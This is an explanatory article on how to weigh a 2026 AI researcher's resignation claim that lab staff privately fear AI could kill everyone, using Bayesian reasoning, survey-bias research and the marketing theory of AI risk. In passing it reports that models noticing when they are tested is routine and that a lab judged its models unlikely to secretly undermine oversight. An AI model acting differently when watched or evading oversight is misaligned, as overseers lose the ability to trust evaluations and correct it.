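# Do AI lab staff privately expect catastrophe? How to test a whistleblower's report

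## What the September 2026 report claimed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, another frontier lab. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that becomes far more capable than people, partly by building its own successors. Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and resigned two months before any of his equity vested, according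 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Researchers had been resigning from AI labs with similar warnings for years. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secret about what the industry's leaders believe. But part of the thread was testimony about other people, which raises questions that an ordinary warning does not.

### Belief claims and danger claims

In one of the later posts, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen "by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while in private he heard them admit to being afraid. The post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed in full, ends with Coxon's own judgment: "No other human activity poses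 this level of danger."

That last sentence is a danger claim, a statement about the risk itself. The sentence about the people building AI is a belief claim, a statement about what other people think. Either claim could be true without the other. Every researcher at Anthropic might sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and be wrong, or the danger might be real and Coxon might have misjudged how many colleagues see it. Coxon's own sincerity is a separate question that settles neither claim, since an honest person can be wrong about both.

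The remark about softened language is a second claim about belief, and it is harder to confirm because someone would need to compare what the same executive told colleagues with what that executive told reporters. It is also second-hand, because Coxon was relaying what others had told him. Courts call such a report hearsay when a party offers it to prove that what the others said is true, and they treat it warily because nobody can question the original speakers.

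Coxon described the two companies differently. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes and were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. This is a little hard to reconcile with his broader phrase "the people building AI", which includes OpenAI's staff. Perhaps Coxon meant that people at OpenAI hold the belief but haven't taken it to heart, as is common with frightening beliefs, or the broader phrase may really describe Anthropic. Either way, the results of testing the belief claim at one lab would not carry over to the other.

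### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered on X within a day. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend.) He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

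City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger soon clarified that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. His follow-up post drew on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company judged it unlikely that the models covered would cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Part of the reasoning, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, was that those models probably lacked the ability to undermine oversight secretly. This reasoning does not lower Hubinger's ten-year figure, because an argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. But his clarification does show that his first post was not a warning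 about the chatbots people were using at the time.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote a longer post, noting at the top that he was speaking in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within the next few years. He also made explicit a claim that Coxon had only hinted at: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and linked to the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, which he had signed. Marks gave no numbers and did not explain how he knew what senior people thought, so his claim about seniority is one informed person's impression, though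 still useful because a survey could test it.

An Anthropic spokesperson, however, told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". The company pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it will slow down or strengthen safeguards. It also said it favoured a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models. When CNN asked for comment, Anthropic referred the reporters to Hubinger's follow-up post.

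None of this addresses whether Coxon had described the staff correctly. Anthropic could easily have objected if it thought its own alignment lead had misrepresented his colleagues, and it did not. That is some evidence that he described them accurately, but not much, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public has good reasons to avoid a quarrel with its safety researchers whatever they have said. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 13 September, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." It is unclear from the remark which of Coxon's claims Amodei accepted. On paddo's reading, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution, since Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and Amodei had just published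 an essay arguing for pacing without a halt.

### How far a report should move anyone

A report like Coxon's is evidence, and there is a standard way to think about how strong a piece of evidence is. Ask how probable it would be if the claim in question were true, then how probable it would be if the claim were false, and divide the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the basic law for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

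posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that at least half of Anthropic's research staff believe AI has a one-in-ten chance or more of killing everyone within ten years. The reader guesses that the chance of some departing researcher publicly announcing this during the year is 30% if it is true and 10% if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The announcement more than doubles the reader's confidence, but the claim is still slightly less likely than not.

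These numbers are invented, and another reader could defend different ones. The 10%, the chance of hearing the same thing from a lab where the claim is false, is the number most worth debating. It is easy to set too low, because a lab where only one researcher in ten holds this fear still employs plenty of people who might resign over it, and the most frightened are presumably the most likely to leave.

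A likelihood ratio also applies to a particular claim, so the same evidence can be strong for one claim and weak for another. Hubinger's post is very good evidence that he puts the risk above 10%. It is weaker evidence that most of his colleagues do, although he wrote "we". It is weaker still as evidence that AI will kill anyone, because he might have written the same words if he were wrong about the problem. A reader can't simply multiply the ratios for Coxon, Hubinger and Marks as if they were independent. Hubinger and Marks were both replying to Coxon's thread, and colleagues who thought it overwrought could easily have stayed out of it.

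### "Could", "more than 10%" and "expect"

People in the field half-jokingly call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. They use the term loosely, and figures that look comparable often are not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton, because many things could go really badly without killing everyone, and Axios gives no date for either estimate. Listeners can learn little from a p(doom) beyond the speaker's mood unless they know what outcome and time span it covers.

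Coverage of Coxon's thread conflated three statements that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that AI *could* kill everyone, which means only that this is possible enough to be worth mentioning. A researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sincerely say it. Putting the chance at *more than 10%* within a decade is a much more definite claim. To *expect* catastrophe, in the ordinary sense, is to think it more likely than not. A researcher with a p(doom) of 12% believes that AI could kill everyone and fully agrees with Hubinger's statement, but still sees an 88% chance that it won't happen. Anyone who expects extinction within the decade must also hold the two weaker views, but neither of those implies a stronger one.

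Coxon's post used "could". Hubinger's used "could" and then "more than 10%", which gives a minimum but no maximum, so readers can't tell from it whether he expects the worst. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the company's board, did use the word "expect" in a statement that week. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that event "most people could die". He therefore expects loss of control under that condition, but says only that most people "could" die as a result.

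Headline writers were less careful. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) ran a subheading in which researchers "privately fear catastrophe", a phrase that could describe someone who gives it one chance in ten or someone who has given up hope. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) kept the word "could" but added "when", as if Coxon had disclosed a date. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned an employee's estimate of a risk into a company's threat. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) objects to this shift from a warning to a deadline. He points out that Coxon's wording was conditional and that a date is an additional claim that needs its own support, since dangerous capabilities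 might arrive by 2030 without anyone deploying them, or without their defeating every safeguard.

Coxon used stronger language on the BBC a few days later. Speaking for himself, he said that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. This gives the headlines some support, since it is closer to "expect" than anything he wrote about his colleagues in the post. But this was his own view, and he may well be more worried than his former colleagues.

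### What changed in the retelling

Most people probably learned of the belief claim from journalists, not from the post that made it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced that post with 24 million views, when the thread's opening post had passed 110 million. Details changed in the retelling.

The worst error was in a CNN story that a Californian television station carried on its website, *‘Gambling with our lives’* by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, which said Hubinger put the chance of extinction over the next decade at *under* 10%. He had written ">10%", as Axios, The Next Web and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) all quote him. Presumably somebody misread the symbol. Anyone who read only the CNN version would have learned from a reputable outlet that Hubinger said the opposite of what he did.

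Some articles also changed the dates. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and credited the result to Coxon, whose post gave no percentage. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, about 4% falls in the first four. Hubinger's figure for 2030 would be higher than that if he thinks the dangerous period is close, but he didn't give one. Even paddo, who quotes Hubinger correctly in the body of his article, gives the period as "this decade" in the summary at the top.

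Claims often lose their qualifications when they are repeated, which usually makes them stronger. The Next Web paraphrased Hubinger's "not clearly on track" as a company "not on a path to finding" a plan. Nolan quoted Marks on human extinction but left out the bracket about similarly bad outcomes. Repetition can also weaken a claim. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life", which is much milder than Coxon's "the people building AI" and "kill us all". Finding a handful of worried engineers would confirm Huamani's version, but confirming Coxon's would take far more.

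None of these errors shows bad faith, and several of the articles are otherwise accurate. But because of the errors, anyone weighing the report has to start from the posts themselves. Coxon had already compressed what must have been many separate conversations into one sentence about "the people building AI", and there is no record of those conversations to check it against.

### Propositions that someone could check

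Axios said the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". That is close to right for the danger claim, at least in the short run. It is too pessimistic for the belief claim, because the beliefs belong to living people at identifiable companies. But the sentence as Coxon wrote it is too vague to be true or false, and it leaves at least four things open.

"The people building AI" might mean pretraining researchers like Coxon, everyone with a technical job, or the executives. Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks chose their work partly because they were already worried. The outcomes described also differ. Coxon wrote of killing "us all" and Marks of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which prompted Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, to ask what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is permanent loss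 of control over the future, but two people who would give different answers cannot be counted as agreeing. The timeframe was the end of the decade for Coxon, ten years for Hubinger and "the next few years" for Marks. A researcher might also put the risk at 30% if the race continues as it is and 3% if governments step in, so a single number given in casual conversation will depend on which future they have in mind.

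Filling in those blanks turns the report into statements that evidence could support or refute:

1. At least half of the research staff at Anthropic put 10% or more on AI causing human extinction within ten years.
2. At least half of the research staff at OpenAI do.
3. Within each lab, the typical estimate is higher among senior staff than among junior staff.
4. Most executives who discussed the risk with the press in 2026 described it in plainly stronger terms to colleagues during the same months.
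5. At least half of the research staff at either lab put *more than 50%* on extinction within ten years.

The thresholds are a choice, and someone could use a quarter of the staff or a 5% risk instead, as long as they decide before seeing the answers. The propositions are largely independent. Coxon's contrast between the two companies suggests that the first might be true and the second false. The third is Marks's claim, and the fourth is Coxon's claim about softened language. The fourth could be false because executives are as blunt in public as in private, in which case Coxon would be wrong about them but the public would be no worse informed. Only the fifth would justify a headline about staff who expect catastrophe, and every line of Coxon's thread could be accurate even if the fifth is false.

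The first question is whether a researcher with Coxon's access could have known any of this, and the second is whether the speakers' money and conduct fit the fear he described. Anonymous questioning, staff surveys, company records and sworn testimony can each help reveal beliefs that people are not fully candid about in public, though whistleblower law and professional ethics help set limits on these methods. Even if all five propositions are true, the danger claim would still have to be argued for separately.

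## How much one employee can know about colleagues' beliefs

The best reason to listen to Coxon on what AI researchers believe is that he worked alongside them for about three years. Even Marcus (2026), a harsh critic of the extinction warning, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon can presumably testify to thinking that is common at OpenAI and Anthropic, though "presumably not universal". But an honest employee can still give a wrong picture of what colleagues believe overall, because that picture depends on where the employee worked and who chose to talk.

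### Whom Coxon was in a position to hear

Coxon spent most of the three years at OpenAI, where Marcus says he worked on a technical team for more than two. Coxon told Axios that he was at Anthropic for just four months, which fits his statement that he left two months before the six-month point at which shares begin to vest. However, paddo relays a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July, which would make his stay ten weeks at most, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Marcus suspects that some of the false numbers came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Four months is the best-supported figure, and that is still a short time in which to learn what colleagues believe.

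The length of Coxon's time at each company matters because he made his stronger claim about the one he knew less well. In the wording CTech quotes, he wrote that "many" at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood them well. His more alarming description therefore rests on four months of observation, and the milder one on three years. He didn't tie his remark about executives who admit to fear in private to either company, so a reader can't tell which period it draws on.

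His rank is also in dispute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called him "low-level", while Marcus finds it absurd to describe someone with his record as entry-level. Even an experienced researcher can work several levels below the executives whose private fears he describes. He may have heard them speak at a company meeting or over lunch, or he may have heard about it from someone else who was there.

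Coxon's job, however, probably made him a better witness. A safety researcher who reports that colleagues are frightened has mostly heard from people who were frightened before they joined. Coxon worked on pretraining, among people whose job is to make models more capable. He hasn't said whether most of the fear he heard came from them, but if it did, it is stronger evidence than the same words from the safety team would be.

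Some of what Coxon told reporters was first-hand. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that models noticing when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". His reports of colleagues' fear are less direct. When a colleague says "I'm scared", Coxon hears the words but has to infer the belief. When a colleague says that the chief scientist is scared, that colleague may also have misheard or exaggerated. Coxon wrote in the post, "I hear the same people express fear privately", which suggests that he heard it directly, but he named nobody and didn't say how many conversations he had. Leaving out names protects his colleagues, but he could have given a count without identifying anyone.

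Tone also gets lost when a colleague's remark is repeated. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A colleague who says "ten per cent, I suppose, who knows" has expressed a real view, but an outsider who later reads that this colleague earnestly believes AI could kill everyone will imagine that the colleague calculated the risk. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) relays a CNN story in which a researcher who had recently left a lab called the subject common at Silicon Valley parties. People at parties don't always speak carefully, which makes their remarks easier to misread.

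### Three ways to overcount

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named this error in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In their best-known experiment, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sandwich board, and told them they could refuse. They then asked each student what percentage of other students would agree to do it. Those who had agreed estimated about 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated about 33%. Both groups were guessing about the same student body, so the two averages could not both be right.

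Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the group, so someone with no other information ought to give it some weight. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement showed in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994) that people mistakenly keep relying on their own choice after they get better information.

Coxon was frightened enough to leave his industry, so he is likely to overestimate how many of his colleagues share his fear. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, shows how natural it is to generalize from oneself. In a post that Slashdot reproduces, he wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected "a great many of my colleagues across the industry" would too. He may be right about them, but he goes straight from his own case to theirs. Coxon seems to have done more than project his fear onto everyone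 around him, since he wrote that many people at OpenAI, where he had worked longest, had failed to take the danger to heart.

The second error can occur even when nobody is biased. Kristina Lerman, Xiaoran Yan and Xin-Zeng Wu described it in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (2016). They drew the same small network of people twice, changing only which three people had a certain trait. When those three were the best-connected people, everyone else saw the trait in at least half of their contacts, but when the three were poorly connected, nobody else did. The effect also appeared in real networks. In one network of political blogs, even when only a fifth of the blogs had a trait, well over half could be linked mostly to blogs that had it.

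Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and only ten are worried, but these ten run the big projects and everyone knows them. If each of the other 90 talks regularly with six of the ten and four of the rest, each will find that 60% of their regular contacts are worried, when the true figure for the lab is 10%. Comparing impressions with each other wouldn't correct the error, because all 90 would share it.

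Marks claims that concern rises with seniority. If he is right, the conditions for a majority illusion exist at his company, because senior people speak at meetings and have more contacts than junior ones. Stronger evidence that the leaders are afraid therefore makes an employee's general impression a less reliable guide to what the other staff believe.

People also choose whom they confide in. *Secrets and Misperceptions* (2014), by the sociologist Sarah Cowan, compared two kinds of secret among American adults, abortions and miscarriages. Abortions are more common, but more people had heard that someone they knew had miscarried. People who opposed abortion were less likely than others to have heard of one among those they knew, because their friends and relatives had kept it from them. Two people in the same circle could therefore have different ideas of what went on in it.

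At a lab the arithmetic might go like this. Out of 100 colleagues, 30 are worried about extinction and 70 are not. Sixty per cent of the worried ones bring the subject up with Coxon at some point, against 20% of the others, so worried colleagues are three times as likely to raise it. He hears from 18 worried people and 14 who are not, and 18 out of 32 is 56%. He would go home thinking, quite honestly, that most of his colleagues were worried. In general, if *p* is the true share of worried staff and *k* is how many times likelier they are to raise the subject, then

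share he hears = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The formula can be run backwards, from what Coxon heard to what was true:

| Worried share among those he heard from | True share if *k* = 1 | True share if *k* = 3 | True share if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 29% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 47% |

A *k* of 10 is plausible because people who think human extinction is far-fetched tend not to bring it up at work. The number may also have grown as colleagues learned of Coxon's own fears, since people confide in those they expect to understand.

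*k* could also be smaller than 1. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among AI researchers in San Francisco, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some people in Silicon Valley use "doomer" almost as a slur. If worried staff keep quiet for that reason and are only half as likely as their colleagues to discuss the subject, then an employee who hears fear from 50% of those who discuss it works in a lab where 67% feel it. When many people hide a view, most of a group can misjudge what the rest think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The stigma is presumably weaker at Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, so a *k* above 1 seems the better guess there. Coxon could help improve that guess by saying who usually started these conversations.

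Sun got around the problem by raising the subject herself, so it didn't matter which researchers would have brought it up unprompted. She interviewed researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for an hour off the record, and asked each of them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea. Her sample still leaves out anyone who would refuse such an interview, and the summary of her work gives no count. She was also careful not to assume that alarming views were widespread. She had heard influential people in AI say they would be content for machines to run the world, which alarmed her, but she told Qureshi that she didn't think the view was common inside the labs.

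### What the colleagues who came forward add

Besides Hubinger and Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, backed Coxon, calling his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. CNN reported dozens of supporters across the industry. This support provides some confirmation, but people who volunteer their views are much weaker evidence than people chosen at random.

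Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and either half of them share Coxon's fear or only a tenth do. If someone picked two researchers at random and both said they shared it, the likelihood ratio in favour of "half" would be 25, because each answer is five times as probable if half the staff are afraid. Now suppose instead that researchers choose whether to come forward, and one in a hundred of those who share the fear will say so in public. About five would come forward if half the lab were afraid, and about one if a tenth were. The chance of seeing at least two is 96% in the first case and 26% in the second, a ratio of less than 4. If one in twenty is willing to speak, at least two will almost certainly come forward either way, so seeing them is almost no evidence for either possibility.

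The total number of volunteers would tell an outsider more if anyone knew what share of frightened staff are willing to post about it, but nobody does. Many of the supporting posts are also irrelevant to the claim about staff beliefs. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the industry needed to slow down. That is Steele's view of what should happen, and it doesn't show what colleagues believe. The closest thing to a headcount came from the former researcher who told CNN anonymously, "A majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone." "Some chance", like Coxon's "could", includes people who think it very unlikely.

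Several critics think the supporters all got their fear from the same source. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) finds Hubinger's figure unsurprising because Hubinger once worked at MIRI, the research institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, makes the point more generally in The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026). He writes that Coxon is "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon probably has these fears because he heard them from someone else, and that the number of frightened experts then becomes "its own kind of evidence".

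This is a serious objection to the danger claim, because ten researchers who all took their estimate from Yudkowsky have not made ten separate assessments of the risk. But it does little harm to the belief claim, since a fear picked up from a book or a colleague is still a fear. Cantrill concedes this when he calls it "indisputable" that fears of extinction are widespread. Circularity would damage the belief claim only if employees were repeating a claim about how many of their colleagues are afraid. A new employee might hear in the first week that everyone at Anthropic is worried, and pass it on, though nobody had ever counted. Coxon could have picked up the claim this way in his four months at the company, and nothing in his posts rules it out.

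The replies to Coxon also came after his thread had already spread. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's account of how a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, but it may make agreement look much wider than it is. Statements from before the thread therefore deserve extra weight, and there are a few. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. This is far milder than anything Coxon wrote, and if a research executive was only then starting to wonder, it fits Coxon's description of OpenAI rather well. Axios said its reporters had been talking for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked".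 People who talk to reporters are a selected group too, but they were selected differently from the colleagues who replied to Coxon, and agreement between two differently skewed samples is stronger evidence than more responses from the same one.

Hubinger and Marks are probably better witnesses than Coxon to what senior people at Anthropic think. Both lead research there, Marks on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check), and they presumably deal with executives and other team leaders far more often than a recent hire in pretraining does. They may well be worse witnesses to what ordinary engineers think, since both have spent their time at the company among safety researchers.

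### Who disputed the account

Press coverage in the ten days after the resignation named no current employee of a frontier lab who said that Coxon had misdescribed his colleagues. paddo headed a section of his article "Nobody Senior Said He Was Wrong". The people who did object were from outside the labs, and they were talking about the danger of AI, not about what lab staff believe. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", according to The Next Web, which also notes that the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic at the time. Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill every human being. A claim that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the thread "outlandish" also circulated, but paddo could find no original source for it.

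The silence of lab staff is weak evidence that Coxon was right. An Anthropic researcher who thought most colleagues were fairly relaxed would have had to contradict the company's alignment lead under their own name, in front of a huge audience and for no obvious reward, and most people would say nothing. Silence from other labs counts for a little more, because someone there who thought the alarm was overblown would have had a friendly audience among people who already use "doomer" as an insult.

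### A case of circular reporting: David Grusch

The best-documented recent example of an investigated second-hand report comes from outside AI. In July 2023, David Grusch, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told a congressional subcommittee under oath that the government had run a secret programme for decades to retrieve and copy crashed craft of unknown origin. He had not seen any such craft himself, but said he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years.

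The Pentagon's office for investigating such sightings, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), published a historical review in March 2024. It interviewed about thirty people who said they knew something, then went to the programmes, companies and officials they had named, and found no evidence of alien technology. Some of the programmes were real and secret but had nothing to do with aliens. In one story, a former officer had supposedly touched an alien spacecraft. When AARO reached him, he didn't remember doing so and thought the story might have come from a time he touched an F-117 stealth fighter. AARO concluded that belief in a hidden programme came largely from "circular reporting" within a group of people who had been repeating it to one another. Grusch's supporters were unimpressed, because AARO is part of the accused department and had not managed to interview him.

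A large number of witnesses, such as Grusch's 40, can make a claim look better supported than it is. If all 40 had heard the story from the same five people, he had five sources, or perhaps one if those five had also heard it from the same person. An investigator has to ask each witness who told them, then question that person in the same way, until they find someone who saw the events firsthand or can't trace the story any further.

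The comparison with Grusch is more favourable to Coxon than it looks. If Grusch had told Congress only that a number of people in and around the intelligence services sincerely believed in a hidden alien programme, AARO's review would have confirmed it, since it describes such a group. His claim about spacecraft failed. Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is similarly modest, and someone could check it at the source by asking them. But agreement among colleagues, however wide, can't establish his claim about the danger, just as it couldn't establish that the spacecraft existed.

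### How many people "some employees" covers

A report about colleagues' beliefs can also mislead by using vague words for numbers. Suppose a news outlet wrote that some employees of a lab would like to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and the lab's chief executive denied wanting this. Both could be right, because five people would be enough to make "some employees" true, and the chief executive's denial covers only one person's view.

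But "some" could mean anything from a handful of employees to nearly half the company, so readers couldn't tell how common the view is. Sun gave her listeners some idea by saying she didn't think such a view was common. Coxon's phrase, "the people building AI", has the opposite problem because it seems to include everyone.

### What to ask the reporter

Coxon has taken questions from the public since he resigned. The answers that Slashdot reproduces are about Skynet and mass unemployment, and don't touch on who told him what. A journalist or a senator with another chance to question him, or the next person to leave a lab with a similar message, could ask the following without requiring anyone to break a confidence:

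1. Roughly how many colleagues have you heard say this, at which company, and in what kinds of job?
2. Who usually brought it up, you or they?
3. Did they already know what you thought?
4. What words did they use? Did they give a probability or a date, and were they being serious?
5. Were they describing their own fear, or telling you about someone else's?
6. How do you know what the executives say in private? Were you in the room?
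7. Which of your colleagues disagree, and how would they put their case?
8. Had you formed this impression before you began to think about leaving?
9. Would any of these people confirm it to someone who promised not to name them?

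## Whether money and conduct fit the stated fear

Good answers to those questions would establish what Coxon heard, but not whether the speakers meant it. Plenty of readers of his thread suspected they didn't. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many of the people who said they were frightened stood to become rich if the sale went well.

### The case that the fear is marketing

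The timing of Anthropic's IPO looked bad. The Next Web reported that when Coxon resigned, the company expected to start marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that it filed on 26 October, only weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on science, had been accusing Anthropic of cynicism for about a year. In October 2025 he posted that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Berrien's *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*, Sacks had also dismissed the company's safety alerts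 as a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic". A sales pitch and regulatory capture are different schemes, so it helps to consider them separately.

If the warnings are a sales pitch, they are aimed at customers and investors. ScheerPost (2026) argues that AI companies are also selling a story about transformational power, and that a machine that could end the world must be worth a great deal. It concedes that this seems a strange way to sell anything, since no car maker boasts about how many people its new pickup truck will kill. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released the full version that November. Amodei was among those behind the 2019 announcement who later left for Anthropic. Marcus has the sequence right, but honest people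 who were cautious at first and then found the risk manageable would have acted the same way.

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring project, quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic wants "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". An established company might want such a regime because a licence costs every applicant roughly the same, and frightened legislators are presumably more willing to create licences. If compliance cost, say, $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily absorb it, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close.

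Coxon later said, at a Stanford event in November, that the labs pay "lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees" and so avoid a mass exodus (Grayson 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, some executives are insincere about wanting to slow down. But they would have no reason to appease staff this way unless many employees were worried, so his theory supports the claim about ordinary staff.

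The marketing theory also conflicts with what Coxon said about executives, if both describe the same people. Executives who were faking fear for investors would sound alarmed in public and relaxed among themselves. Coxon said that executives tone down their fear for the press and admit it in private.

### Replies to the marketing theory

The fear is much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a February 2015 blog post, about ten months before he and others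 announced OpenAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of extinction a corporate stunt, because he had been in the field longer than either company had existed.

This shows that nobody invented the fear to sell shares in 2026, but some people may still be using it to sell them. Krueger himself acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. Goedecke concludes that the worriers have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". That is fair to someone who was writing about this in 2010, but an engineer who joined a lab last year has no such record.

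Most large technology firms play the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that nearly all AI runs on, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. If talk of extinction reliably raised valuations, Huang would have had more reason than almost anyone to talk about it. Altman also talked about extinction less as OpenAI grew. By November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he left the subject out of his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age".

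Still, spreading fear could benefit Anthropic without benefiting Meta or Amazon. Meta and Amazon already had huge businesses that regulators could interfere with, while Anthropic was a newcomer that could stand out as the careful one. So the large companies' silence is evidence against the idea that the whole industry is spreading fear for profit, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic is.

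The details of the laws Anthropic has supported are more useful here. A company trying to shut out small rivals would want rules that fall on them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so nearly all start-ups escape those duties. This counts against Sacks's complaint that the company was "damaging the startup ecosystem". It doesn't settle the matter, because a federal licence for chips and models could be much harsher on newcomers than the Californian law.

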